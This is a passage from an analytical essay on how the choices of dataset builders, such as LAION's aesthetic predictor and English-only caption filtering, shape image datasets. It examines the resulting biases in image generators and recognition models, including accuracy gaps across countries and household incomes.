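Taylor and colleagues conclude that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste, and his statements support this for the decisions they cover. It is less clear how much those decisions changed the scores. The models he chose among were trained on the same ratings and predicted them about equally well, so they probably gave most pictures similar scores. They could still have differed on pictures at the extremes, and the smaller subsets come entirely from one extreme. Running the rejected models on the same pictures would show how many selections change, but neither Schuhmann nor Taylor and colleagues report doing this.

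His choice of training sets probably mattered more, because it determined whose ratings counted and for how much. AVA holds about 53.7 million ratings (255,530 pictures × 210.1 ratings each), against some 176,000 for Simulacra and 40,000 for the logos, so 99.6% of the ratings come from the photography site. But the predictor learns from one averaged score per picture, and each dataset went in once, so AVA accounts for about 60% of the training examples, Simulacra for 34% and the logos for 6%.

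A Simulacra volunteer had far more influence than a photographer. Changing one vote from 1 to 10 raises the training score of a photo with 201 ratings by 9/201, or about 0.04, but it raises the score of a picture with a single rating by 9. The 50 most active volunteers also supplied 87.4% of Simulacra's ratings. If they spread their ratings evenly over the pictures, they determined the scores of about 30% of the predictor's training images.

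Taylor and colleagues write that a single person chose the majority of the ratings in Simulacra and LAION-Logos. They base this on the median of one rating per picture, so it means that a typical picture had only one rater. Different pictures had different raters, although the wording could easily suggest that one person did most of the rating.

Simulacra's documentation warns that its raters were mostly western, educated and rich, and that their preferences would lean towards the "nerdy" and "esoteric". Caldas Vianna raised a similar objection early on in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, arguing that such ratings come from people who are already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote. That is true of the Discord volunteers but not of the photographers, who judged one another's competition entries between 2002 and 2012.

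Buschek and Thorp found that the 50 busiest reviewers on the photography site's leaderboard had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Most of these reviewers were middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities. Buschek and Thorp conclude that the taste of a very small group shaped the results, and mention a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin. Their own figures make that unlikely for this part of the data. Even if all 7.5 million reviews had ended up in AVA, they would make up about 14% of its ratings, an average of less than 0.3% each, so the engineer could influence the predictor only where many other members agreed with him.

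Those members may well have agreed about a lot, since they shared a language, a hobby and a set of competition rules. They scored each photo against a theme, so a picture of the sky competed with other pictures of the sky. Taylor and colleagues point out that AVA's builders had found lower scores in contests on themes such as fear, and that unconventional photos divided the voters most. AVA records every vote, but Schuhmann trained on the averages. A photo that everyone rated 5 and one that half the voters rated 1 and half rated 9 both enter the training data as a 5. According to *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, a copy of the model's documentation, the score estimates how much people like an image on average. The model learned this from the ratings of this community of photographers and about 300 AI enthusiasts.

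The phrase "one viewpoint" describes Schuhmann's final design decisions better than it describes the ratings. About fifty volunteers had much of the influence, and the photographers had more.

According to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the team behind the image generator ERNIE-Image had its own annotators rate a varied set of pictures and trained its own scorer. In the team's comparison, LAION's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The team was promoting a rival scorer, and its choice of pictures may partly explain the low correlation. In a passage reprinted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea, a company that makes image generators, calls LAION's predictor highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. Krea tuned a model to its own team's preferences instead,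 and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement advertises that model as "opinionated". These cases support the first link, since builders with other tastes rejected the predictor and built alternatives.

### Which captions go with high scores

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on LAION's own subsets and on two art collections. They counted a picture as highly rated if it scored 6.5 or above, because researchers often use the subset with those scores to fine-tune generators or to represent high-quality pictures.

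For LAION's subsets, they measured whether certain words appeared more often in the captions of highly rated pictures than chance would predict. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(term, top) = log [ P(term and top) / (P(term) × P(top)) ]

Suppose a term appears in 2% of all captions and in 3% of the captions in the top subset. The expression in brackets is then 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, which has a natural logarithm of 0.41 and a base-2 logarithm of 0.58. Taylor and colleagues do not state which base they used, so a PMI of 0.5 could mean that a term is 65% more common than chance (natural logarithm) or 41% more common (base 2). Their conclusions rely on whether values are above or below zero and on the order of the terms, and the base does not affect either.

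Captions that mention women were over-represented among highly rated pictures, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented in the top subset, while terms for Jews and Muslims were under-represented. Asian and African terms were better represented than Latino, Caucasian or European ones. Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women with the "male gaze", the idea that Western art has long presented women for a male viewer's pleasure. Krea's complaint about women gives some independent support for this result, but not for the explanation.

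Captions don't reliably identify who is in a picture. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom write "white" or "European" in a caption because they treat it as the default, so the low value for "European" may be weak evidence of how the predictor scores pictures of Europeans. A caption containing "Muslim" may also belong to a news photo or a book cover, which might score low regardless of who appears in it.

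Some of these differences could also come from the websites that supplied the pictures. The 25 most common sources supply about 36% of the pictures that scored at least 4.5, but about 52% of those that scored at least 6.5. The higher-scoring group includes more sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. An artist who sells prints probably uses different words to describe women than a clothing shop does. Comparing captions from the same website would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the source.

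The predictor had also already removed about half of the English pairs from the audit's baseline, leaving the 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. If that cut-off disadvantages some groups, these PMI values will not reflect it.

### Museum pieces and paintings

The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York publishes images of its collection with details of each object's maker, material and department. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 of them, and only 177 reached 6.5. Some of the departments scored as follows:

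| Department | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 | 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 15 | 6,685 |
| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 13 | 60,889 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 | 30,597 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 49 | 12,292 |
| Arms and Armor | 4.82 | 0 | 7,260 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 6,191 |
| Medieval Art | 4.70 | 0 | 6,887 |
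| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 | 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.30 | 0 | 30,011 |

Stable Diffusion's builders used a threshold of 5 for its first version, so the medians matter more for that model than the 6.5 cut-off. At a threshold of 5, more than half of the museum's European paintings would pass, compared with less than half of its Islamic and African works.

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, western taste. They allow that part of the gap may arise because the predictor scores flat, figurative works higher. The table suggests that this explains a large part of the gap. Greek and Roman art is central to the western tradition, yet it has the lowest median score, below the African and Islamic departments. Arms and Armor and Medieval Art also have no images that reach 6.5. Of the 177 highly rated images, 176 are paintings, prints,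 drawings or photographs, and one is stained glass. Museums photograph vases to document them, and hobby photographers would probably give such pictures low marks no matter who made the vases.

European sculpture would be a useful comparison, but Taylor and colleagues print the same three figures for European Sculpture and Decorative Arts as for Modern and Contemporary Art. This looks like a mistake, because with those figures the departments' totals add up to about 37,000 fewer images than the whole collection.

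Flatness doesn't fully explain the ratings, because all the highly rated works are by Western or Japanese artists, although Chinese and Indian paintings are flat too. Of the 60 Japanese woodblock prints that scored 6.5 or higher, 55 are by Hokusai or Hiroshige, both best known in this collection for landscapes. Either familiarity in the West or a liking for landscapes could produce that result. Comparing only landscape paintings from several cultures would show which matters more.

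Testing on WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, avoids some of these complications. The version that Taylor and colleagues used contains 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The predictor gave its highest scores to realistic pictures. Of the realist works, 5.9% scored at least 6.5, compared with 0.5% of cubist works and no abstract expressionist works. By subject, 11.7% of cityscapes reached that score, as did 4.9% of portraits, 3.8% of landscapes and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

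Two painters of French street scenes may account for much of the figure for cityscapes. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès and to 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard. If WikiArt classes all of these as cityscapes, they make up 376 of the 539 that passed. Without them, 163 of 4,218 cityscapes would pass, or 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The gap between realistic and abstract art is too wide to be explained by a couple of painters.

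Taylor and colleagues suggest that "a measure of photorealism" would describe the score more accurately than "aesthetic quality". But in a small set of examples, the ERNIE-Image team found that LAION's predictor gave casual snapshots and anime, which is not photorealistic, higher scores than the team thought they deserved. The team attributes this to training data from AI-art communities, an explanation that omits the 60% of the data that came from photographers. Both observations may be correct, since a predictor trained partly on competition photos and partly on AI fantasy pictures could give high scores to two quite different styles, but a handful of examples is too few to be sure.

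People would probably disagree much less about the pictures with the lowest scores. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how the dataset's builders filtered 39 million LAION pictures. An aesthetic score was the second-strictest filter, after image size. The low-scoring pictures were mostly colourless and contained a lot of text, and the builders judged that the scores generally agreed with human perception. Someone who loves abstract expressionism might discard the same pictures. A particular group's taste matters more as the threshold rises, because a high threshold also excludes pictures that many people would call good.

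### Does the taste reach generated pictures?

The audit establishes the second link by showing that this filter's scores leave a measurable pattern in the data it keeps. The filter's best-documented uses are in image generators, so the third link would need separate evidence that it affects the labels or captions that recognition and captioning systems produce.

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, measured how varied generated pictures are. They asked four generators for ten everyday things, such as a house or a car, in each of 16 countries, and collected 160,000 pictures. A vision-language model then answered questions about each picture, for example what kind of road was visible. It also rated how wealthy the scene looked and how well maintained the object was, both from 1 to 5. For a question with K possible answers, the diversity score is

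diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1), where H = −Σ p log p

and p is the share of pictures that received each answer. With four possible answers, a generator that always produces the same one scores 0. If its pictures divide evenly between two answers, e^H is 2 and the score is 1/3. An even division among all four scores 1.

FLUX.1 produced the most polished pictures, with average ratings of 3.82 for wealth and 4.73 for maintenance. Its diversity score for maintenance was only 0.15, so almost everything it depicted was in good condition. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of the four generators, had the lowest averages, 2.41 and 3.23, and the most varied objects. All four still showed less varied objects than a collection of real photographs, which scored 0.60 for variety compared with an average of 0.44 for the generated pictures. The generated pictures also followed national stereotypes. Across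 the four generators, 77% of the car pictures for Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those for the United States showed a paved one.

The measurements depend on another model's output. Its answers about objects and backgrounds matched those of human annotators in 86% of 240 checks, and its wealth ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with ratings by people from the countries concerned.

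Basu and colleagues did not test any aesthetic filter, though one could produce pictures that are attractive and alike, as FLUX.1's are. Their comparison offers little support for blaming LAION's filter. They left out the first version of Stable Diffusion, which Schuhmann ties to his subset. Taylor and colleagues note that LAION's datasets went into the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and that developers have since become reluctant to disclose their training data. In the comparison, the newer generators, whose data is harder to trace, are less varied. The four generators also differ in design and in the tuning they received after training, so any of these could explain the difference in variety.

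Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a generator, one on a random sample of LAION's English pairs and the other on an equally large sample chosen by aesthetic score. They could then count how often each copy depicts women, landscapes or abstract forms when the prompt doesn't specify. In *LACON*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one generator on data filtered to different degrees, but they tightened the aesthetic threshold together with thresholds for watermarks, sharpness and amount of detail, and measured only the quality of the results.

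There is more direct evidence about another use of aesthetic scores, in which some developers tune a finished generator by rewarding it for pictures that a scoring model rates highly. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared three generators tuned for aesthetics with the models they were based on. A language model rewrote 300 COCO captions to request flaws that people usually avoid, such as blur, gloom or a chaotic composition. The tuned generators tended to make conventionally attractive pictures anyway. All three differed from their base models on one scoring model's ratings by far more than chance would explain, though one showed no significant difference on another test. The same scoring model gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 points, while typical attractive AI-generated pictures can reach 10 to 15.

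The taste built into a scorer can therefore override a user's explicit request. Guo and colleagues studied newer scorers than Schuhmann's. Tuning also pushes a generator towards high scores more directly than filtering does, because it rewards the generator's own pictures. LAION's predictor may have had a similar, weaker effect on Stable Diffusion through the choice of training data, but nobody has isolated that effect.

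## Which countries the pictures come from, and how recognition does elsewhere

Researchers can count photos by country without making subjective judgments, but the country is hard to determine because most pictures on the web have no reliable record of where they were taken.

The 45% American share of ImageNet mentioned earlier comes from *No Classification without Representation* (2017), by Shankar, Halpern and colleagues. The team, working at Google, used web addresses and accompanying text to infer which countries the pictures came from, for part of ImageNet and about 2 million pictures in Open Images. In the paper, India's share of the located ImageNet pictures is 2.1%, not the 1.2% that Raji and colleagues give. In Open Images, the United States had 32%, and six countries in North America and Europe together had 60%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models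 learn from billions of image-text pairs.

### Finding the country in a caption

For those larger collections, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, looked for place names in the captions. Place names can be ambiguous: Buffalo is a city and an animal, and there is a Cambridge in England and another in Massachusetts. The team therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out any place name in the caption. A program looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of places, and the model used these to choose a country. On 5,000 captions that the team had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the model named were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found. In a test of simple word matching covering 57,000 places, only 24% of the answers were right.

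The team counted pictures of 20 things that exist almost everywhere. Nine are buildings or rooms, such as houses, kitchens and hotels, and six are landscapes, such as beaches and valleys. The other five are cars, roads, jewelry, wedding dresses and flags. A caption that mentions a house may belong to a photo of the people who live there, so crowd workers checked roughly 600 pictures of each thing. The team used their answers to train a classifier that discarded irrelevant pictures.

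Basu and colleagues applied this method to up to a million English captions per thing in each of three datasets: the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B, and Google's Conceptual 12M (CC12M). The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, African countries for 3.8%, and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries accounted for 77.2%.

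These shares cover only the captions that name a place, and more than half name none. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions give no location, compared with 17% of hotel captions. The captions without a location could change the result in either direction. An American writing for other Americans has little reason to mention the country, while a tourist back from Kenya probably will, so the true American share may be higher than the counted share. A caption can also name a place other than where the picture was taken. The team's examples of located captions include an advertisement for a wooden-framed American flag, which could have been photographed anywhere.

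A country's share of a dataset correlates strongly with its total GDP, at 0.82 on average across the three datasets. In Re-LAION, the correlation is only 0.26 with population and 0.22 with GDP per person. GDP is the product of these two numbers, so its much stronger correlation is probably due in large part to the United States, which has the highest GDP and the most captions.

Because countries differ in how many beaches and cars they have, Basu and colleagues compared Re-LAION with real-world figures for eight of the things, such as the number of households for houses and the length of coastline for beaches. They called a country under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real share, and over-represented if it was at least one and a half times that share. On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% over-represented. The United States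 was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

Some of the measures used for comparison are poor. The team used average elevation for mountains, which ignores a country's size, and jewelry exports for jewelry, although people photograph the jewelry they wear. The number of households is a more convincing measure for houses, and by it 47.5% of countries have too few houses in the data.

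### More pictures do not always mean more variety

A country could have few pictures that nevertheless show many sides of it. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues compared every picture of a thing from one country with every other and used the Vendi score:

variety = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Here the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of pictures. The result works like a count of distinct pictures. A hundred copies of one photo score 1, fifty copies each of two photos with nothing in common score 2, and a hundred unrelated photos score 100.

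Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the rank correlation in Re-LAION was only 0.54. Norway had 715 pictures of roads and a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 and a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads through scenery, while the Mexican ones also show people and traffic, and their captions often concern police and migrants. A varied set of pictures can therefore still portray a country unfairly, since pictures from news stories about the border can be more varied than holiday photos.

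Basu and colleagues then compared the data with the output of Stable Diffusion 1.3, which learned from LAION's English pairs. They generated 250 pictures of each thing in each country. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. Most of the generated pictures looked reasonably realistic, but almost none of the real pictures had a close match among them. Generated Indian cars tended to be old and run-down, although the real pictures showed many kinds.

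The third link, from data to output, is therefore less direct than critics sometimes assume. Here the model produced a stereotype that one would not have predicted from a count of its training pictures. The loss of variety may come partly from the short prompts, which named only a thing and a country. The aesthetic filter may also have contributed, because the team compared the generator with LAION's English pairs in general, not with the high-scoring subset.

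### What the web and the builders each contribute

Basu and colleagues also counted Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions from Re-LAION. These counts help separate the skew that was already on the web from the skew that builders add by keeping only English captions. The table gives each continent's percentage of the captions that name a place.

| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp-1B, English | CC12M, English | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Greek | Re-LAION, Japanese | Re-LAION, Hindi |
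|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The rule of keeping only English captions leaves out many pictures of South America that are already on the web. The continent's share of located captions is 16 times as large in Spanish as in English, though both sets come from the same archive of web pages. Taking half the located captions from each language would raise South America's share from 1.6% to 14%.

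The same mixture would lower Africa's share slightly, from 3.7% to 3.0%. English is an official language in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, so an English-only rule does not exclude the continent, and yet its share is tiny. That suggests that most of Africa's shortage comes from the web itself. But none of the other four languages is widely spoken in Africa, and counts of French, Arabic or Swahili captions might tell a different story. (The Hindi figures cover only five of the 20 things, because there were too few captions for the rest.)

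Among English captions, the builders' other choices made less difference. LAION and DataComp both started from Common Crawl and filtered it in different ways, while Google used its own crawlers for CC12M. Even so, the three datasets share 12 of their 15 most common countries. North America's share varies by about nine percentage points because the builders' procedures differed, but any team that collects English captions from the web will probably get a similar mix of countries.

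### Accuracy by country and income

A skewed dataset harms recognition only if things such as bedrooms look different from place to place. To test whether it does harm, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own communities that matched certain labels. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled their pictures of bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. When the team mapped which parts of the pictures most influenced the answers, the maps highlighted the faces, although the clothes might seem the more obvious cause. The test may have understated the problem, because the participants used search engines that rely partly on image classifiers and so favour pictures a classifier can already recognise.

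In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues ran a broader test at Facebook with photos from Dollar Street, a project of the Swedish non-profit Gapminder. Gapminder sent photographers into homes around the world to photograph the same list of household things, and recorded each family's income. The researchers ran 20,455 of the photos through five commercial services and one model trained on public data. Human judges then decided whether any of a system's top five answers matched the photo's label.

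All six systems were less accurate on photos from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for families with less than $50 a month than for families with more than $3,500. It was also about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. For a photo of soap from Nepal, every system's top label was "food". Poor homes are more common in some countries than in others, so the team repeated the analysis on 2,221 photos from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so location can't be the only cause.

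Gapminder later worked with the engineering group MLCommons and others to turn Dollar Street into a training dataset, with 38,479 pictures from 404 homes in 63 countries. According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the team tested seven networks trained on ImageNet. Even the best barely passed 20% accuracy in the poorest quarter, homes with $27 to $200 a month. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of DeVries and colleagues, who scored more generously by letting a judge accept any of five freely worded answers.

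The Dollar Street team then gave one of the networks, a ResNet, extra training on some of the Dollar Street pictures, and its accuracy rose to 70% or more in every income group. This supports the third link, because the network's output changed when its training data did. It doesn't prove that pictures of poor homes caused the improvement, because extra training also teaches a network Dollar Street's categories and labelling habits, and accuracy rose for rich homes too. Training a second network on the same number of pictures, all from rich homes, would show how much the pictures of poor homes contributed.

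Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, collected pictures in a different way. They paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, at a cost of $1.08 per picture, and got 61,940 pictures spread almost evenly over regions and objects. They tested CLIP and a model trained on part of ImageNet:

| Region | ImageNet model, % correct | CLIP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
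| Europe | 69.9 | 85.8 |
| Americas (Central and South) | 68.6 | 84.4 |
| West Asia | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| East Asia | 63.3 | 79.9 |
| Africa | 62.7 | 78.7 |

CLIP was much more accurate than the ImageNet model in every region, but the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa was about 7 points for both models. For 31 of the 40 objects, CLIP's accuracy varied between regions by more than chance would explain. Wealth alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the East Asian pictures came mostly from China, Japan and South Korea. The photographers all had smartphones and worked for an online company, so GeoDE probably includes few homes as poor as the poorest in Dollar Street.

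### How a stove gets the wrong name

CLIP recognised 95% of GeoDE's stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia. Suppose someone photographs a flat induction plate with a pan on it, and CLIP compares the picture with 40 names, including "stove" and "cooking pot". CLIP learned to match pictures to "stove" from web pictures whose text contained that word. If most of those showed a large cooker with an oven and four burners, the induction plate will match "stove" rather weakly, while the pan matches "cooking pot" well. With scores of, say, 0.25 for "stove" and 0.27 for "cooking pot", CLIP will label the photo "cooking pot". The error would come from having too few induction plates described as stoves in the training data, not from a bad photo or a wrong label in GeoDE.

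People had trouble with the word "stove" too. GeoDE's workers sent in too few pictures of stoves until Ramaswamy and colleagues defined one as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". That definition brought in induction plates but excludes charcoal and wood. In Dollar Street, a picture labelled "stove/hob" from a home in Togo shows charcoal, so what counts as a stove depends on the dataset. Both teams wanted to represent the whole world but defined the category differently, which is a small but clear example of the first link. The choice also affects the measured gap, because a test that excludes charcoal stoves can't count a model's failures to recognize them.

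### Why the gap exists

Photo quality can explain at most part of why models do worse on pictures from poor homes. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), a study at Meta, used about 14,000 Dollar Street photos. CLIP's accuracy, again counting the top five answers, fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. A photo's resolution had almost no correlation with whether a model recognised it, but dark lighting and partly hidden objects did go with errors in poor homes. Yet a gap of 7 points remained in GeoDE, whose workers were told to photograph each object in good light and with nothing in front of it.

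To look for other causes, ten annotators from Southeast Asia compared each photo with three typical photos of the same thing. From a list of 16 factors, such as pose, colour and texture, they ticked whatever set it apart. Gustafson and colleagues then calculated, for each factor:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

The ratio is the relative increase in how often annotators ticked a factor for photos the model got wrong, compared with all photos. If they ticked it for 5% of all photos and 10% of those the model got wrong, the ratio is 1. For CLIP, texture had the highest ratio, 0.88. Annotators had ticked it for 10.2% of the photos from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

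The method is partly circular. The team chose as typical the photos that a standard network recognised with most confidence, so photos that look different from them are likely to be harder for networks to recognise. Texture also affects too few photos to account for the gap. If CLIP failed on every low-income photo ticked for texture and a better model got them all right, accuracy would rise by at most 10.2 points, less than half of the gap. When the team tested a network trained to rely less on texture, accuracy on those photos rose from 25.2% to 29.3%, which adds about 0.4 points across all the low-income photos.

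There is more evidence that accuracy drops because the objects themselves differ. Roofs and ceilings differed greatly between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly differed. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for the quarter of objects that differed most as for the quarter that differed least. Gustafson and colleagues also found that the number of ImageNet pictures in a category explained little of the drop. Pictures from poor homes could still be scarce, because ImageNet could contain thousands of pictures of stoves but hardly any from Togo. Such a shortage would fit the improvement after extra training on Dollar Street.

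Other errors may come from the labels. DeVries and colleagues noticed that some of Dollar Street's "refrigerators" are pots that poorer families use to keep things cool. The test counts the answer "pot" as a mistake. The photographers had a list of things to look for, and a family without a refrigerator presumably showed them what it used instead.

Gustafson and colleagues tried to check whether such labels made sense to local people. Their first annotators had rejected the label on 2,476 photos, or 18.1%. The team showed these photos to people in several countries (79 people in six countries according to the main text, but 44 in five according to the appendix). People from the region where the photo was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time. The team concluded that regional differences in how people understand the labels were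 not an important source of variation.

The result counts against the idea that locals accept names which outsiders find odd. But it doesn't show that the labels were right, since the locals rejected about half of them. The most disputed labels were toilet paper, refrigerators, toothbrushes and sofas, all things for which a poor household may use a substitute. Sofas were also the objects for which texture was most strongly associated with errors in Africa, so perhaps some of the things labelled as sofas were something else.

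### Naming things by what they are for

Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, relabelled Dollar Street by function. For example, they grouped beds and straw mats under "sleeping". Language and vision models generated the descriptions and object names, and the team corrected 1,458 of the names by hand. Twenty-one people from seven countries checked a sample of the descriptions and accepted 90%. A language model classified the object in the picture as not matching the original label in an average of 38% of cases per category.

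The team then tested how well CLIP could find the right photos. If 100 photos had the label "bed", CLIP picked the 100 photos that best matched a text, and its score was the share of those that had the label. The text was either the label's name, "bed", or a description such as "an object that provides a place to sleep". Across 270 labels, using descriptions instead of names reduced the gap in scores between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points. The model and the photos were the same in both versions, so part of the gap must come from the name.

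CLIP found fewer of the right photos overall when the text described an object's function instead of naming it. For example, describing a dishwasher as an object that cleans dishes brought up photos of cooking utensils. The gap between rich and poor homes may therefore have narrowed partly because results got worse for rich homes. Combining the name with the function worked better. Results improved markedly for poorer homes and fell only slightly for richer ones.

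Nwatu and colleagues also took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled data, including the calabash and the earthen pot, and looked for them in the category lists of seven datasets. COCO had 2 of them, the ImageNet challenge had 8, and Open Images, whose list is far longer, had 61. Thirty-four were in none of the seven lists, although some may be there under a synonym.

GeoDE had none of the 100, even though its pictures are spread evenly across regions. Its builders wanted objects that exist in every region, so they dropped candidates such as the camel and merged churches, mosques and temples into "religious building". That made the comparison between regions fair, but it also removed the things that only some regions have.

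### Do better models narrow the gap?

The gap had not shrunk by 2023, even though models had improved a great deal since 2019. Gustafson and colleagues found similar drops in accuracy for poorer homes in CLIP and in models of several other designs, one of them trained on about a billion images.

In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) compared 27 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their score, also called STAMP, measures how much more alike a model's outputs are for two pictures from the same category than for two from different categories. It is calculated without pictures from Dollar Street, but it ranks models in nearly the same order as their accuracy on Dollar Street does, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate for every income group, but they gained more on pictures from richer homes, so the gap in percentage points grew. The gap relative to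 accuracy showed no significant trend. For example, if a weak model were right on 20% of pictures from poorer homes and 40% from richer ones, and a better model were right on 30% and 60%, accuracy would be half again as high for both groups, but the gap would have grown from 20 points to 30.

The comparison used only 1,600 pictures, from households living on $210 to $1,841 a month, so it leaves out the poorest families, on whose pictures recognition did worst in earlier tests. Its classifiers also choose from ImageNet's fixed list of categories, whereas a vision-language model can answer in its own words and might describe an unfamiliar stove correctly without naming it.

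The most recent vision-language model in these studies is SigLIP 2, from 2025. Nwatu and colleagues found that it too did better on richer homes when they searched by name, and that searching by function reduced the gap by 11 points. None of the studies tested a vision-language model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest systems still have the gap.

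## Training experiments that change the data and keep the rest fixed

The cleanest test of the third link, from data to output, is to train the same model twice and change only the data. This also measures the size of the effect.

### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 recognition datasets, including ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, Caltech 101 and Torralba's own 80 Million Tiny Images, and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset each picture came from. It chose the correct dataset for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for random guessing. Most builders of these datasets had wanted a varied sample of the visual world, and if they had all succeeded, their pictures would have been very hard to tell apart.

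Some datasets contain more city streets and others more countryside, which makes it easier for a classifier to tell which dataset a picture came from. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the pictures in five datasets, and the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech 101 mostly shows cars from the side, ImageNet has a lot of racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often block part of the car.

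They then tested whether such habits affect recognition. For each of six datasets, they trained a classifier on 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without one, and tested it on all six. The score, average precision, is 100 if the classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one.

| Trained on | Score on the same dataset | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
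| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech 101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |

The average score fell from 53.4 to 27.5 when the test came from another dataset. These averages partly reflect how hard each test is. When Torralba and Efros looked for people instead of cars, the ImageNet classifier did better on the other datasets (33.9) than on its own (20.7), because two of those tests were very easy.

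A fairer comparison keeps the test fixed and changes only the training data. On ImageNet's cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while classifiers trained on the other five datasets averaged 29.4. On PASCAL's cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0 and the one trained on PASCAL scored 35.2. Swapping one team's data for another's can therefore roughly halve a score or barely change it, depending on the teams.

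Torralba and Efros also estimated how many training examples from one dataset it takes to match one from another. In a related test, where the detector had to locate cars in PASCAL images, a LabelMe car had 0.26 times the training value of a PASCAL car, so it took about four LabelMe cars to match one PASCAL car.

Some of these differences come from disagreements between builders. According to Torralba and Efros, the teams behind LabelMe and MSRC deliberately collected complex scenes in reaction to datasets like Caltech 101, which show a single object in the middle of the frame. Here a small group's idea of what a picture should look like shaped its dataset, as the first two links require. The experiment swapped whole datasets, so it can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from that idea.

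### The same game with pictures from the web

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with much larger collections, using a million pictures each from the Flickr collection YFCC100M, Google's CC12M and DataComp-1B. A modern network identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, while guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

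Liu and He checked that the network was finding real differences by drawing three random samples from the Flickr collection and treating them as separate datasets. The network could memorise small samples, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

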